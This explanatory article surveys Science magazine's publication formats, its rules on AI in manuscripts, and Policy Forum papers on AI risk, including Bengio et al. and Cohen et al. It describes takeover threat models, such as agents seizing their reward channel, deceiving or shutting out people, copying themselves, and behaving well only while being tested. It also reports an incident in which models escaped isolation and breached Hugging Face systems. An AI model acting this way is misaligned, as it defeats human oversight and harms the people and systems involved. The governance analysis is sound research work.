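# Science magazine as a publisher of papers on AI risk and governance

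## The journal, its types of article and its rules on AI

Science is a weekly journal that covers every field of research. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a membership society in Washington, DC, publishes it. The journalist John Michels founded the journal in 1880 with money from Thomas Edison, and it became the association's journal in 1900. It has around 130,000 subscribers. Its impact factor, a measure of how often papers cite a journal's recent articles, was 45.8 in 2024, among the highest of any journal, along with that of its British rival Nature.

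Since 2023 Science has also become one of the main places where researchers argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Some of its articles on the subject report experiments, and some are arguments by well-known scientists about what governments should do. Both kinds carry the journal's name and look much the same in a list of references, so it helps to know how each comes to be published.

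The editor-in-chief is Holden Thorp, a chemist who was chancellor of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and then provost of Washington University. He has run Science and its sister journals since 28 October 2019, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *H. Holden Thorp, PhD*.

### Who writes what, and who checks it

A research article, such as the study of how chatbots shift people's political opinions, reports new experiments, data or methods. The journal's editors screen submissions, and outside specialists review those that pass. Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, a guide from a company that sells manuscript checks, reports from Science's own published figures that in 2025 the editors sent 15% of submissions out for peer review and accepted 5.3%. The median wait for a first decision was eight days. A paper that reaches reviewers therefore has roughly a one-in-three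 chance of acceptance.

Perspectives are short commentaries by scientists on other researchers' new results, usually written at the editors' invitation. All four in Science's issue of 1 January 2026 discussed research in that issue. One, by the astronomer G. A. L. Coleman, explained another team's discovery of a free-floating planet, which was reported about seventy pages later.

Editorials are opinion columns that run at the front of the journal. Thorp writes some and guests write others, and the editors themselves decide whether to print one.

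Staff reporters and freelances write the news stories and answer to news editors. According to Science's call for freelance journalists, the news section does not accept stories from academic researchers, company representatives or press officers who want to promote their institutions. A freelance who currently writes press releases for a university may not cover that university. So a news story about an AI paper is reporting that the paper's authors did not help write.

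The Policy Forum is the format that matters most for AI governance. It is a short article, usually two or three pages, in which authors argue for a policy or analyse one. Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper on extreme AI risks is a Policy Forum. AAAS has told authors that these pieces should analyse the policy implications of recent results or discuss where science and society meet, and that "opinion is acceptable but other views should be acknowledged".

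It is hard to establish whether outside experts review Policy Forums. AAAS press releases have labelled some of them "Reports and Proceedings" and another "Peer-Reviewed Publication", and university repositories tend to list them as peer reviewed. The AAAS press release *First Editorial of 2026* (Phelan, 2026) also used "Reports and Proceedings" for an opinion column by Thorp, so that label seems to cover anything that is not a research paper and is weak evidence either way. Repository entries may reflect only the journal's general standing.

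Two other sources give better evidence on whether Policy Forums are peer reviewed. An older version of the journal's instructions, which a contributor quoted in the Academia Stack Exchange thread *are comments considered publications*, allowed for peer review of commentary "at the Editors' discretion". Those instructions listed the Policy Forum under commentary, and the January 2026 issue still does, alongside Perspectives, book reviews and letters. The law professor J. B. Ruhl and two environmental researchers, who read five years of Policy Forums for a study of the format, wrote that the articles undergo editing and "in many cases" outside review.

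Editors probably select and edit every Policy Forum and send many, though not necessarily all, to outside reviewers. Readers can't assume that a particular one was reviewed without some specific sign of it. Reviewing an argument also differs from reviewing an experiment. A referee can check that the facts in a Policy Forum are right and that it presents opposing views fairly, but there is usually no new data set to examine, and disagreeing with the recommendation is not the same as finding an error. Science's brochure for subscribers describes research articles as "peer-reviewed" and lists editorials and Perspectives under news and editorial coverage.

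### What becomes of a Policy Forum

*Engaging policy in science writing* (Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts, 2019) is the closest thing to a systematic study of the Policy Forum format. It covers all 220 Policy Forums published from 2011 to 2015 and rates each one's policy engagement as high, medium or low. Articles rated "high" stated a specific policy position or proposal, who should act on it and what they should do. Those rated "medium" made a proposal but left the actors or the actions vague, and those rated "low" made no proposal.

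A piece on economic rewards for blood donors scored high because it named steps for the World Health Organization to take. A piece on methane leaks from American gas systems scored medium because it proposed concrete measures but did not specify who should carry them out. A piece that presented a method for mapping the growth of new companies, and suggested the method might have implications for policy-makers, scored low.

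Just over 40% of the articles were rated low, meaning they proposed no policy, even though the section exists for policy. Almost 33% were rated medium and just under 27% high.

Legal and policy sources made up over a third of the references in high-engagement articles, compared with just under 25% in medium-engagement articles and 12% in low-engagement ones. The author teams differed much less. People with law or policy affiliations made up 39% of authors on high-engagement articles and 31% on low-engagement ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

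Surprisingly, high-engagement articles averaged a little over 100 scientific citations each, medium ones about 200, and low ones more than 250. The pattern held when the researchers allowed for a few articles with enormous counts. They called it a potential "perverse incentive" because scientists who say exactly who should do what tend to receive fewer citations, which universities use when deciding promotions.

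That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the test compares three group averages without adjusting for scientific field or the age of each article. A low-scoring article may also attract citations because it presents a method or finding that other scientists can use, which a list of demands on regulators does not. Ruhl and colleagues suggest something similar. They also point out that citations are a poor gauge of influence outside universities, and they did not try to measure whether any article changed a policy. Law journals cited the average Policy Forum less than once, and only four of the 220 more than five times.

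The sample ends in 2015, before the current debate about AI. It is still a reason to be cautious about judging AI governance papers by their citation counts, because a heavily cited Policy Forum may contain no specific recommendations.

### AI in the journal before 2022

In those years Science's coverage of AI was mostly about what the technology could do. A special issue in July 2015 carried reviews of machine learning and language processing, and an interview in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed his fears for the field. Papers on poker and board games followed. In 2018 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of chess, shogi and Go and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. The paper with the clearest bearing on policy came in 2019, when Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm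 that American health systems used to pick out patients for extra care. The algorithm used each patient's predicted future costs as a measure of illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it scored Black patients as healthier than they were. The team calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Some later authors in Science would hold up this kind of research, which measured harm from a system already in use, as a better example to follow than more speculative warnings.

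### The rules on AI in manuscripts

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In an editorial on 26 January 2023, *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author*, Thorp announced that papers could not include text, figures, images or graphics from ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and that a program could not be an author. He wrote that breaking these rules would be "scientific misconduct no different from altered images or plagiarism of existing works".

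Thorp's main reason was that authors at Science already signed a licence declaring their work original, and he thought generated text did not qualify. He and his executive editor, Valda Vinson, also thought it prudent to wait until it was clearer which uses scientists would accept. The formal rule was slightly less strict than the editorial. *AI in Publishing*, a set of slides by Vinson and Kmec, two of the journal's senior editors, quotes it as prohibiting generated text and images "without explicit permission from the editors".

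The ban on AI-generated text lasted less than ten months. On 16 November 2023, the Science journals began to accept AI help with writing, provided that authors disclosed it in the cover letter and the acknowledgements. Authors had to give the tool, its version and the full prompt, and they remained responsible for accuracy and plagiarism. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reported the change, but its headline slightly overstated it, because a chatbot still could not be an author. AI-generated images and multimedia still needed the editors' permission. Reviewers could not use AI tools at all, because pasting an unpublished manuscript into a chatbot might breach its confidentiality.

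Thorp and Vinson conceded that their first stance had been "very restrictive". They attributed the new one to changes at other bodies that set norms for journals, including the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. They added that using AI in the research itself had always been acceptable if the methods section disclosed it.

Thorp returned to the subject in the first issue of 2026 with an editorial called "Resisting AI slop" ("slop" is the popular word for careless machine-made content). The blog post *RESISTING A.I. SLOP* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes it at length. By then the rules had three tiers. Authors may use a language model to make their text clearer or to help gather references without mentioning it. They must declare anything beyond that, such as drafting part of the manuscript, and they may not use AI to create figures.

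There is no sign of another reversal since. The guidelines that Manusights checked in October 2026 follow the same scheme in more detail:

| What the author used AI for | What Science requires |
|---|---|
| Polishing language, searching the literature, formatting reported data | Nothing |
| Drafting or translating text, editing charts of research data | Declaration in the acknowledgements, with model and version |
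| Generating or analysing data, writing code that changes what a program does | Description in the methods section, with model and version |
| Making or editing illustrations | Not allowed, unless the editors agree to an exception |

Editors may grant the exception in the last row to papers about AI, so a study of fake images, for instance, can include examples of them.

The journals rely largely on trust to enforce their AI rules. They run software that looks for plagiarism and manipulated images, but Manusights found no step in the published policies for detecting AI-written text. The journals have also removed the threat of a misconduct finding from their guidelines. Editors "may decline to move forward" with a paper if its authors used AI inappropriately, and the usual procedures for corrections and retractions apply after publication.

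Thorp's main argument in the editorial was that AI makes more work for a journal. Software can flag a missing data set or a suspicious figure, but a person then has to decide whether the flag is right. His example was a project with the company DataSeer, which checked 2,680 Science papers from 2021 to 2024 and found that data had been shared for 69% of them. He called this encouraging, though it is perhaps less so because the journal requires authors to share the data behind every research article. There may have been good reasons for not sharing data in some of the other 31%. He also argued, in a passage that Phelan quotes, that a small family of journals can put more human effort into each paper and is therefore "less susceptible" to slop, but he acknowledged that no system catches everything.

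### Editorials on AI risk

The rules concern honesty about who wrote a manuscript, and an editor could support them whatever they believed about the dangers of AI. Strictly speaking, the journal has no view on those dangers. According to a notice in each issue, all articles, including editorials, are signed and express their authors' opinions, not official positions of AAAS. It is therefore nearly always wrong to report an editorial as "Science says".

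Thorp himself is skeptical of big claims about AI. In "Resisting AI slop" he doubted that AI would cause catastrophic job losses, recalled that online courses were once supposed to put universities out of business, and asked readers to wait for verification before accepting "bombastic statements" about AI and the scientific literature. In "Hating and loving AI in 2026", published in his newsletter, he called the technology a two-edged sword and complained about bad AI summaries of research. Both pieces are about hype and publishing, and neither discusses loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

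Guest writers have gone further. In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, used the editorial *AI safety on whose terms?* to criticise the field of AI safety. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models and was planning a summit. Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed that big AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research even as they cut the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They judged the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and wanted a "sociotechnical" one. Lazar explained on his research group's website that this meant studying an AI system's risks within the social systems around it. Their position on AI risk is mostly about who should define the problem and which experts should work on it.

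Nelson wrote in Science again on 15 January 2026. In *The mirage of AI deregulation*, Nelson (2026) argued that President Trump's plan to override state AI laws was a highly interventionist policy passed off as deregulation.

In June 2026, *Science* published the editorial that comes nearest to a warning about control, by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a computer scientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. According to a summary by Liu Xia (2026) in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, they argued that AI systems are coming to understand people better than people understand AI, and gave three causes. AI increasingly helps to design other AI, by a process that humans cannot follow. AI systems also talk to one another in large groups, where their exchanges may drift away from human language and reasoning. And agents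 that adapt to their users build increasingly detailed models of what those users want and fear.

The two authors worry partly that AI systems will tell people what they hope to hear, and that people will lose the habit of questioning them. They think researchers need to monitor how the systems affect human goals and judgement, as well as how the systems behave. One of the authors helps run research at a company that sells such systems. Readers may take this as a reason for suspicion or as a sign that some people inside the industry share the concern.

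## Two 2024 papers on extreme risk and loss of control

In the spring of 2024 Science ran two Policy Forums in which researchers asked governments to treat loss of control over AI as a practical danger. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published on 5 April, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed banning one kind of AI system. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) followed on 20 May with *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which proposed a much longer list of safeguards for the most capable systems in general. The two papers share three authors, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

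### From preprint to summit

The May paper began as a preprint in October 2023. Two dozen experts released it with a policy supplement as Britain prepared to host the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, according to Common Dreams' *Tech Experts Warn Humanity Must Act Now to Avoid 'Societal-Scale' Damage*. The Science version appeared online the day before a second summit opened in Seoul. The University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, said governments had done too little in the six months between the two summits.

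The text changed a good deal between the preprint and the *Science* version. In the preprint, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues simply stated that nobody knew how to align AI reliably with complex values. For *Science*, they explained two ways in which training goes wrong. They expanded their list of five research problems to nine, in two groups, and added safety cases and rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain milestones. They had called for regulators to have access to advanced systems before deployment, but in *Science* they called for outside auditors to have access from the start of development. It is not known whether referees prompted any of these changes.

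"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" calls itself a "consensus paper", but the consensus is among its 25 authors. According to its abstract, researchers do not agree on how extreme risks arise or how to manage them. The authors are an unusual group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, the Chinese Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman, who died before publication.

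### From flawed goals to loss of control

Bengio and colleagues based their argument on the pace of progress. Each year, spending on training the best models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times as cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times as efficient. If those figures multiply, the effective resources behind the best models were growing about tenfold a year. Bengio and colleagues saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level, and thought systems able to outperform people in many critical domains might arrive within this decade or the next.

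Companies were also trying to build autonomous systems, which could pursue goals and act in the world by themselves. Such a system might end up with a goal that nobody intended. Developers train it with a reward signal, a score for good behaviour, and the score usually captures only part of what they want. A system scored by customer ratings, for example, may learn to flatter customers. Training also never covers every situation, so a system can behave well throughout training and then go wrong in a new situation.

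An AI system with a bad goal is much less dangerous if people can switch it off. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" notes that people have never fully learned to control even ordinary software, since computer worms have long spread and evaded detection. An AI system skilled at hacking, persuasion and planning could be far harder to stop. It might copy itself across servers, win people's trust, acquire money or plant security flaws in the code it writes.

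People could also lose control without such scheming. Companies and armies that pay people to check AI decisions may lose out to rivals that have stopped checking, so they may voluntarily give AI important roles. The worst outcomes the authors thought possible were large-scale loss of life and "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

The authors qualify nearly every step in this chain with "may" or "could", and they attach no probability to any of them. They argue for acting now because "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation", but they do not estimate either cost. Their claim is easier to accept for measures with small downsides, such as protecting whistleblowers, than for a halt to development, which would also delay the cures and higher living standards they expect from AI.

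### What Bengio and colleagues asked for

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. It calls for two groups of research. The first aims to make AI reliably safe by overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing output, making them behave predictably in new situations, understanding their inner workings, reflecting the values of the many populations they affect, and preparing for failures so far seen only in theory or the lab. The paper says this work needs breakthroughs and acknowledges that they might not come in time.

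The other group is meant to help governments manage AI and to limit the damage when safety measures fail. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of whether a system is inclined to use them, assessment of risk in society as a whole, and defences against misuse. The authors stressed that a test can show that a system has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one. A slightly different setting or further training may bring the ability out.

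"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" called on big tech companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety problems and ethical use. The paper described this as comparable to spending on capabilities, though a third would be half as much if all the rest went to capabilities. It is also unclear what would count toward the third. Robustness is one of the problems listed, and a company might work on it anyway because customers dislike unreliable products.

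Their demands on governments were more precise:

- **Insight.** Regulators should require incident reports and registration of frontier AI systems, and monitor the use of supercomputers. Auditors should work on site with "white-box" access, meaning that they can examine a model's internals, and with permission to train it further.
- **Safety cases.** A developer should have to present a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. Governments would set the limits and employ experts to check the argument.
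- **Liability.** Developers should answer for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, including harms that foreseeably follow from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour they can't predict.
- **Licensing and halts.** For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be ready to license development, restrict the systems' autonomy, stop work on them and demand security that can withstand hackers working for a state.

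Until such laws were ready, companies were to publish if-then commitments stating the specific safety measures they would take if they found specific dangerous capabilities in their systems. Outsiders were to scrutinise these commitments.

The safety case is probably the best idea on the list. It puts the burden of proof on the people who know the system best, and people who doubt that AI will advance much further have little reason to object, because a weak system is easy to show safe. But it depends on regulators who can spot a bad argument. According to the Oxford release, the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million a year, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration.

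### The case for banning some agents

Most of those safeguards assume that a system can be tested or convincingly argued to be safe. Cohen and colleagues wrote about systems for which they thought neither was yet possible. A long-term planning agent (LTPA) is an algorithm designed to produce plans and rank them by how well it predicts they will serve a given goal over a long period. The main example is a reinforcement learning agent that plans far ahead. Reinforcement learning agents are programs that learn to choose whatever actions earn the most reward.

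Michael Cohen, the lead author and then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, explained the reasoning in a September 2024 podcast interview with the Center for AI Policy. Reward reaches an agent through something physical, such as a button that a person presses or a number in a computer's memory. An agent can get reward by doing its job or by taking over the button. Once it controls the button, it can keep its reward at the maximum for as long as nobody takes the button back. People are the obvious threat, so the agent has an incentive to deceive them and shut them out. The risk of interruption never falls to zero, so the agent can always gain by using more energy to reduce it. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

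Whether an agent gets more reward by trying to seize its reward channel than by obeying depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 units of reward a day by obeying. If it tries to seize the channel, it earns nothing for 10 days, and after that 1 unit a day with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. Over N days, obeying yields 0.5N units, while trying to seize the channel yields an average of 0.7 × (N − 10).

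| Days the agent counts | Reward from obeying | Average reward from seizing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 30 | 15 | 14 |
| 35 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 63 |
| 365 | 182.5 | 248.5 |

Seizing brings the agent more reward than obeying only if it counts more than 35 days of reward. So an agent that obeys when it counts a month of reward becomes dangerous, with the same abilities, when it counts a year. If people cut the chance of a successful seizure to 0.55, the break-even point rises to 110 days, and at 0.5 or below seizing never brings more reward.

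Cohen limits the time horizon in his own design, "boxed myopic" AI. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and tries to maximize only the reward it gets before the door opens, so it gains nothing by influencing the outside world. He concedes that the design would be inconvenient for many commercial uses.

The result depends on several assumptions, which Cohen set out in the interview. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people, and must act rationally under uncertainty, gathering information when worthwhile. It must not rule out in advance that tampering with its reward channel would bring high reward, and experimenting with that channel must not have extreme downsides. A takeover must also be possible.

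The assumption about tampering seems the most disputable. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, and a trained AI system might likewise end up caring about something other than its reward. Cohen grants the point about people and says nobody understands the brain well enough to explain it. He expects capable agents to be different, because an agent that considers different explanations of where its reward comes from should do better in a complicated world. His argument is plausible, but it is a prediction about how training will turn out. In its profile of Cohen, LawZero, the AI safety non-profit that Bengio founded, describes his finding as "subject to several assumptions" and his research as mostly a search for agents that violate them.

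### Why not test the agents first?

A developer can test whether an agent would escape by giving it a real chance to do so, but then it may succeed. The developer can instead stage a fake chance, but an agent that sees through the trick has every reason to behave until its release. Cohen worries that such tricks will work for years on weaker systems, producing good results in hundreds of papers, and then fail on the first system able to recognise a test.

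An incident in 2026 shows that realistic tests can be dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in which the company had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The test did harm outside the laboratory, though it was not a takeover and doesn't show that the models were after their own reward.

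Cohen and colleagues concluded that "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs". They also wanted strict controls on the resources needed to build one, including mandatory reporting. Regulators would treat a system as dangerously capable if it was trained with enough resources that it might have dangerous abilities. In the interview, Cohen suggested limiting the number of computing operations to between "10 to the 20 something" and "maybe 10 to the 30 something". That range spans a factor of roughly ten billion, and the companies affected would depend on where in it the limit fell. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people and relax the rules as the science improves. He accepts that the ban would stop some harmless systems.

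In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, agreed about the danger but objected to relying on a limit on training, because agents now get much of their reasoning ability from computation they do while working. He would regulate how long an agent may act without a person involved. Under his proposal, if experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, the agent may take T in a row.

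A regulator could at least count an agent's consecutive actions. But a cap on them assumes that developers have already removed every harmful individual action, and a few steps may be enough for a serious cyberattack. The cap also limits an agent's opportunities without changing its incentives. An agent that values reward over a year still gains from seizing its reward channel if it can do so within the permitted number of actions.

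### Mitchell's objection

Two weeks before the Cohen paper, Science published a column by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The column criticizes a view of intelligence that many warnings about extreme AI risk share, though it is not a reply to either paper. Mitchell (2024) quotes Bengio's earlier example of an AI system that is told to fix climate change and designs a virus to kill off people.

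Mitchell observed that AI researchers often treat intelligence as one agent's power to maximise a reward. Most people who study human and animal minds would say that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be increased or decreased. Human intelligence depends on a body, on emotions and on other people, and many of these researchers doubt that a disembodied machine could capture even its "cognitive" part. People's goals are also not fixed, and greater intelligence helps people understand what others intend and adjust. Mitchell added that forecasts about AGI rest mostly on intuition, which has a bad record in this field. For example, some scholars once thought that a machine would need general human-level intelligence to win at chess.

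Two days later, Bowen Xu, a doctoral student at Temple University, replied in *Response to “Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence”* (Xu, 2024). He accepted that abilities depend on bodies but argued that a system can learn in a general way even if its knowledge is specialised. He also objected that defining intelligence as reward maximisation, as in a definition Mitchell had quoted, misleads people into thinking that an AGI would pursue a single goal. He thought it should have many goals, learned from its environment and sometimes in conflict. This does little to address concerns about agents that developers do build to maximise reward.

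A better reply is that Cohen and colleagues don't need a theory of general intelligence. Cohen said in the interview that he is concerned with agents capable of escaping human control, whatever they are called. How people form their goals has little bearing on a program that developers built to maximise reward. Understanding people's intentions makes an agent considerate only if it has some reason to respect them, and otherwise makes it better at deception.

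Doubts about disembodied machines also look weaker now. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged in September 2026 that its Astra model could find unknown security flaws, and ways to exploit them, in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Four academics have argued in Nature that general intelligence is already here "by reasonable standards", as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reported. Mitchell's complaint about evidence holds up better, because Cohen's argument describes what an agent would do if it met certain conditions, and neither Science paper showed that any real system met them.

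### How people received the papers

The Bengio paper got press coverage as part of the news from Seoul, and some of that coverage stayed close to Oxford's press release. The opening sentence of the Irish Examiner's *Experts warn world leaders to 'get serious' about risks of AI* matches the release's almost word for word. Russell's remark in the release that advanced AI systems "are not toys" had appeared in Common Dreams seven months earlier. The coverage shows that the authors were good at getting attention, but it is little evidence of whether they were right.

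Hebrew University pages saved in mid-2026 list 232 citations for Bengio and colleagues and 32 for Cohen and colleagues. The famous names and the summit may partly explain the gap, and a broad survey of risks is also easier to cite in passing than a proposal for a ban. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the writer praised the longer paper and said its "very respectable cast of authors" would affect how policymakers read it, but added that this was no reason to think the paper's claims were true.

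Cohen complained that academics rarely engage with his argument. By his account, they say that they don't deal in speculation or that some other problem worries them more. He is not a neutral source, but neither reply identifies a flaw in his reasoning.

### The demands in late 2026

Safety cases have made the most visible progress. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November the company had introduced safety cases, along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to set the limits and check the arguments, so a company's own procedure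 meets only part of their demand.

If-then commitments have been tested in practice. Astra was the first model that OpenAI classified as "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a level that requires stronger safeguards. In August the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model over cyber risks. But Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as Astra neared the threshold. The new version may well be stricter, but a commitment that a company can revise when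 it is due to take effect is weaker than the independently scrutinised kind called for in the paper.

The Science paper does not deserve credit for these changes. The speaker in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* traces the idea behind if-then policies to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in early 2023, before the paper's preprint appeared. OpenAI cites the growing abilities of its models and its own security incidents as reasons for the changes.

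Outside scrutiny has moved more slowly. In October 2026 OpenAI was still asking governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before deployment, whereas the paper called for access from the start of development. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing costs, but that is a running expense and doesn't show whether a third of research spending goes to safety.

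The ban on capable LTPAs has fared worst, since companies now train models specifically for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such model, which staff used internally. It failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. That is a sensible response to visible mistakes, but Cohen objects that it stops working once a model can tell when it is being tested.

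## Policy papers that put evidence first, and a test of DNA screening

The groups led by Bengio and Cohen asked governments to act before anyone had shown that a real AI system could escape control. Other researchers argued in the Policy Forum that governments should first ask how much danger AI adds beyond what people can already do without it. They also worried that rules written for hypothetical dangers would mostly hurt developers who give their models away.

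### Marginal risk and open models

Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) make this case in *Considerations for governing open foundation models*, a three-page paper in the issue of 11 October 2024. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that people can adapt to many tasks. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model works. Anyone can then download the weights, run the model privately, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the downloaded copies.

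The ten authors wanted governments to look at marginal risk, the risk that an AI system adds beyond what is possible with existing tools. They compared open models with closed models and with older technology such as search engines.

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain fraud. Twenty succeed with a search engine, 25 with a closed chatbot whose safeguards usually hold, and 30 with an open model. The open model plays a part in 30 frauds a year, but its marginal risk is 10 compared with the search engine and 5 compared with the closed chatbot. If banks add a check that stops half the frauds, the total falls to 15, fewer than the 20 before either model existed.

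The same ten people had reviewed the main kinds of misuse in a longer policy brief from Stanford, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023). They found little good evidence that open models made most kinds worse. People who spread disinformation struggle more to reach an audience than to write the material, so the platforms that carry it are a better target for rules. Phishing emails do their damage through malware, which filters and operating systems can catch whether a person or a model wrote the email. Some studies had shown chatbots giving out worrying facts about pathogens, but the same facts were on Wikipedia, and an attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it.

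Sexual imagery was the clear exception. People had used open image models to make fake nude pictures of real people and images of child abuse, and closed models had better safeguards against this. The authors still objected to one popular remedy, a licence for models that need huge amounts of computing power, because it would miss these image models, which need far less.

Nine of the ten also joined a larger group, including Lazar and Nelson, to write the position paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), which turned the comparison into six steps. An analyst names the threat, establishes how bad it already is, lists the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily the defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. The group checked seven earlier studies and found six of the analyses incomplete.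 They noted that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models have increased the risk.

They assessed two cases themselves, and judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images and low for automated searches for software flaws. The second judgment, now dated, assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence. OpenAI's Astra is a closed model, but an open model with the same hacking ability would need a new assessment.

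Much of the Science paper concerns rules that don't mention open models but burden them more than closed ones. According to AcaWiki's summary, the authors kept several examples from the brief. If developers are liable for whatever users generate, a company that can monitor and block its users may be able to comply, but one whose model runs on other people's computers cannot. Watermarks, hidden signals that mark text or images as machine-made, can disappear when someone modifies the model. Developers who publish their training data also risk lawsuits that rivals avoid by keeping theirs secret.

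These are good points about cost, but they don't settle who should bear it. When a manufacturer can't control a dangerous product after selling it, people often take that as a reason for more liability, which Bengio and colleagues also wanted.

The comparison also depends heavily on its baseline. If each new open model allows five more frauds a year than the last, each release looks minor compared with the one before, but after ten releases there are 50 more frauds a year. The size of the harm matters too. A rise of half a percentage point in the success rate might be tolerable for fraud but not for attempts to start a pandemic. And because nobody can recall published weights, evidence that emerges after a release may come too late. Kapoor and colleagues conceded that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

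American officials were already using the idea when the Science paper appeared. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, weighed the marginal risks of open models and advised the government to monitor them but not to restrict them for now. If Bommasani's group influenced that advice, it did so through its earlier papers. The same month, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) reported that the conflict between "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps was receding.

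### The evidence dilemma

On 31 July 2025, Bommasani published in Science again, with 19 co-authors including Nelson and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. In their Policy Forum, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, they asked how evidence should inform AI policy, how good the current evidence is, and how policy could produce more of it.

Fields differ on what counts as evidence. Health officials rely on randomised trials and observational data, while economic officials also accept forecasts based on theory. The authors wanted evidence about AI to be credible and useful to officials in making decisions, and they recommended focusing on marginal risk. They did not say how much evidence is enough to justify a given rule, which is the main point of disagreement in this debate.

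They did warn that a demand for evidence can become an excuse to delay regulation. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to emphasize uncertainty and delay regulation. Fossil-fuel companies misled the public about climate change while anticipating severe harm in their own internal reports. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said that "the desire for evidence has been used to stymie governance".

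The authors took their account of the evidence from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which Bengio led and 96 experts wrote. The report found that AI was already causing harm through scams, sexual imagery, unreliable output, bias and breaches of privacy. The evidence was only partial for large job losses, AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

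That leaves governments with what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may pass useless rules, and if they wait, people may go unprotected. Bommasani and his co-authors recommended rules that would themselves bring evidence to light:

- Governments should encourage developers to test models before release and to work with trusted outside testers. Both should publish the conditions, including who paid, how much time and access the testers had, and whether they were free to report bad results.
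- Big AI companies should have to disclose their safety practices and test results to the public as well as to officials, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm.
- After release, somebody should collect reports of harm, as the American cybersecurity agency does for cyberattacks. Nobody had yet settled who must report, what counts as an incident or whom to tell.
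- Outside researchers who test safeguards in good faith should have legal protection. To measure how easily people can misuse a model, researchers often have to break its terms of service, and they risk a ban or a lawsuit.
- Governments should strengthen defences outside the AI system, such as secure software or checks by companies that sell biological materials. These also reduce dangers that have nothing to do with AI.
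- Officials should help experts to reach a consensus, or at least to establish what they disagree about, much as climate scientists do through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

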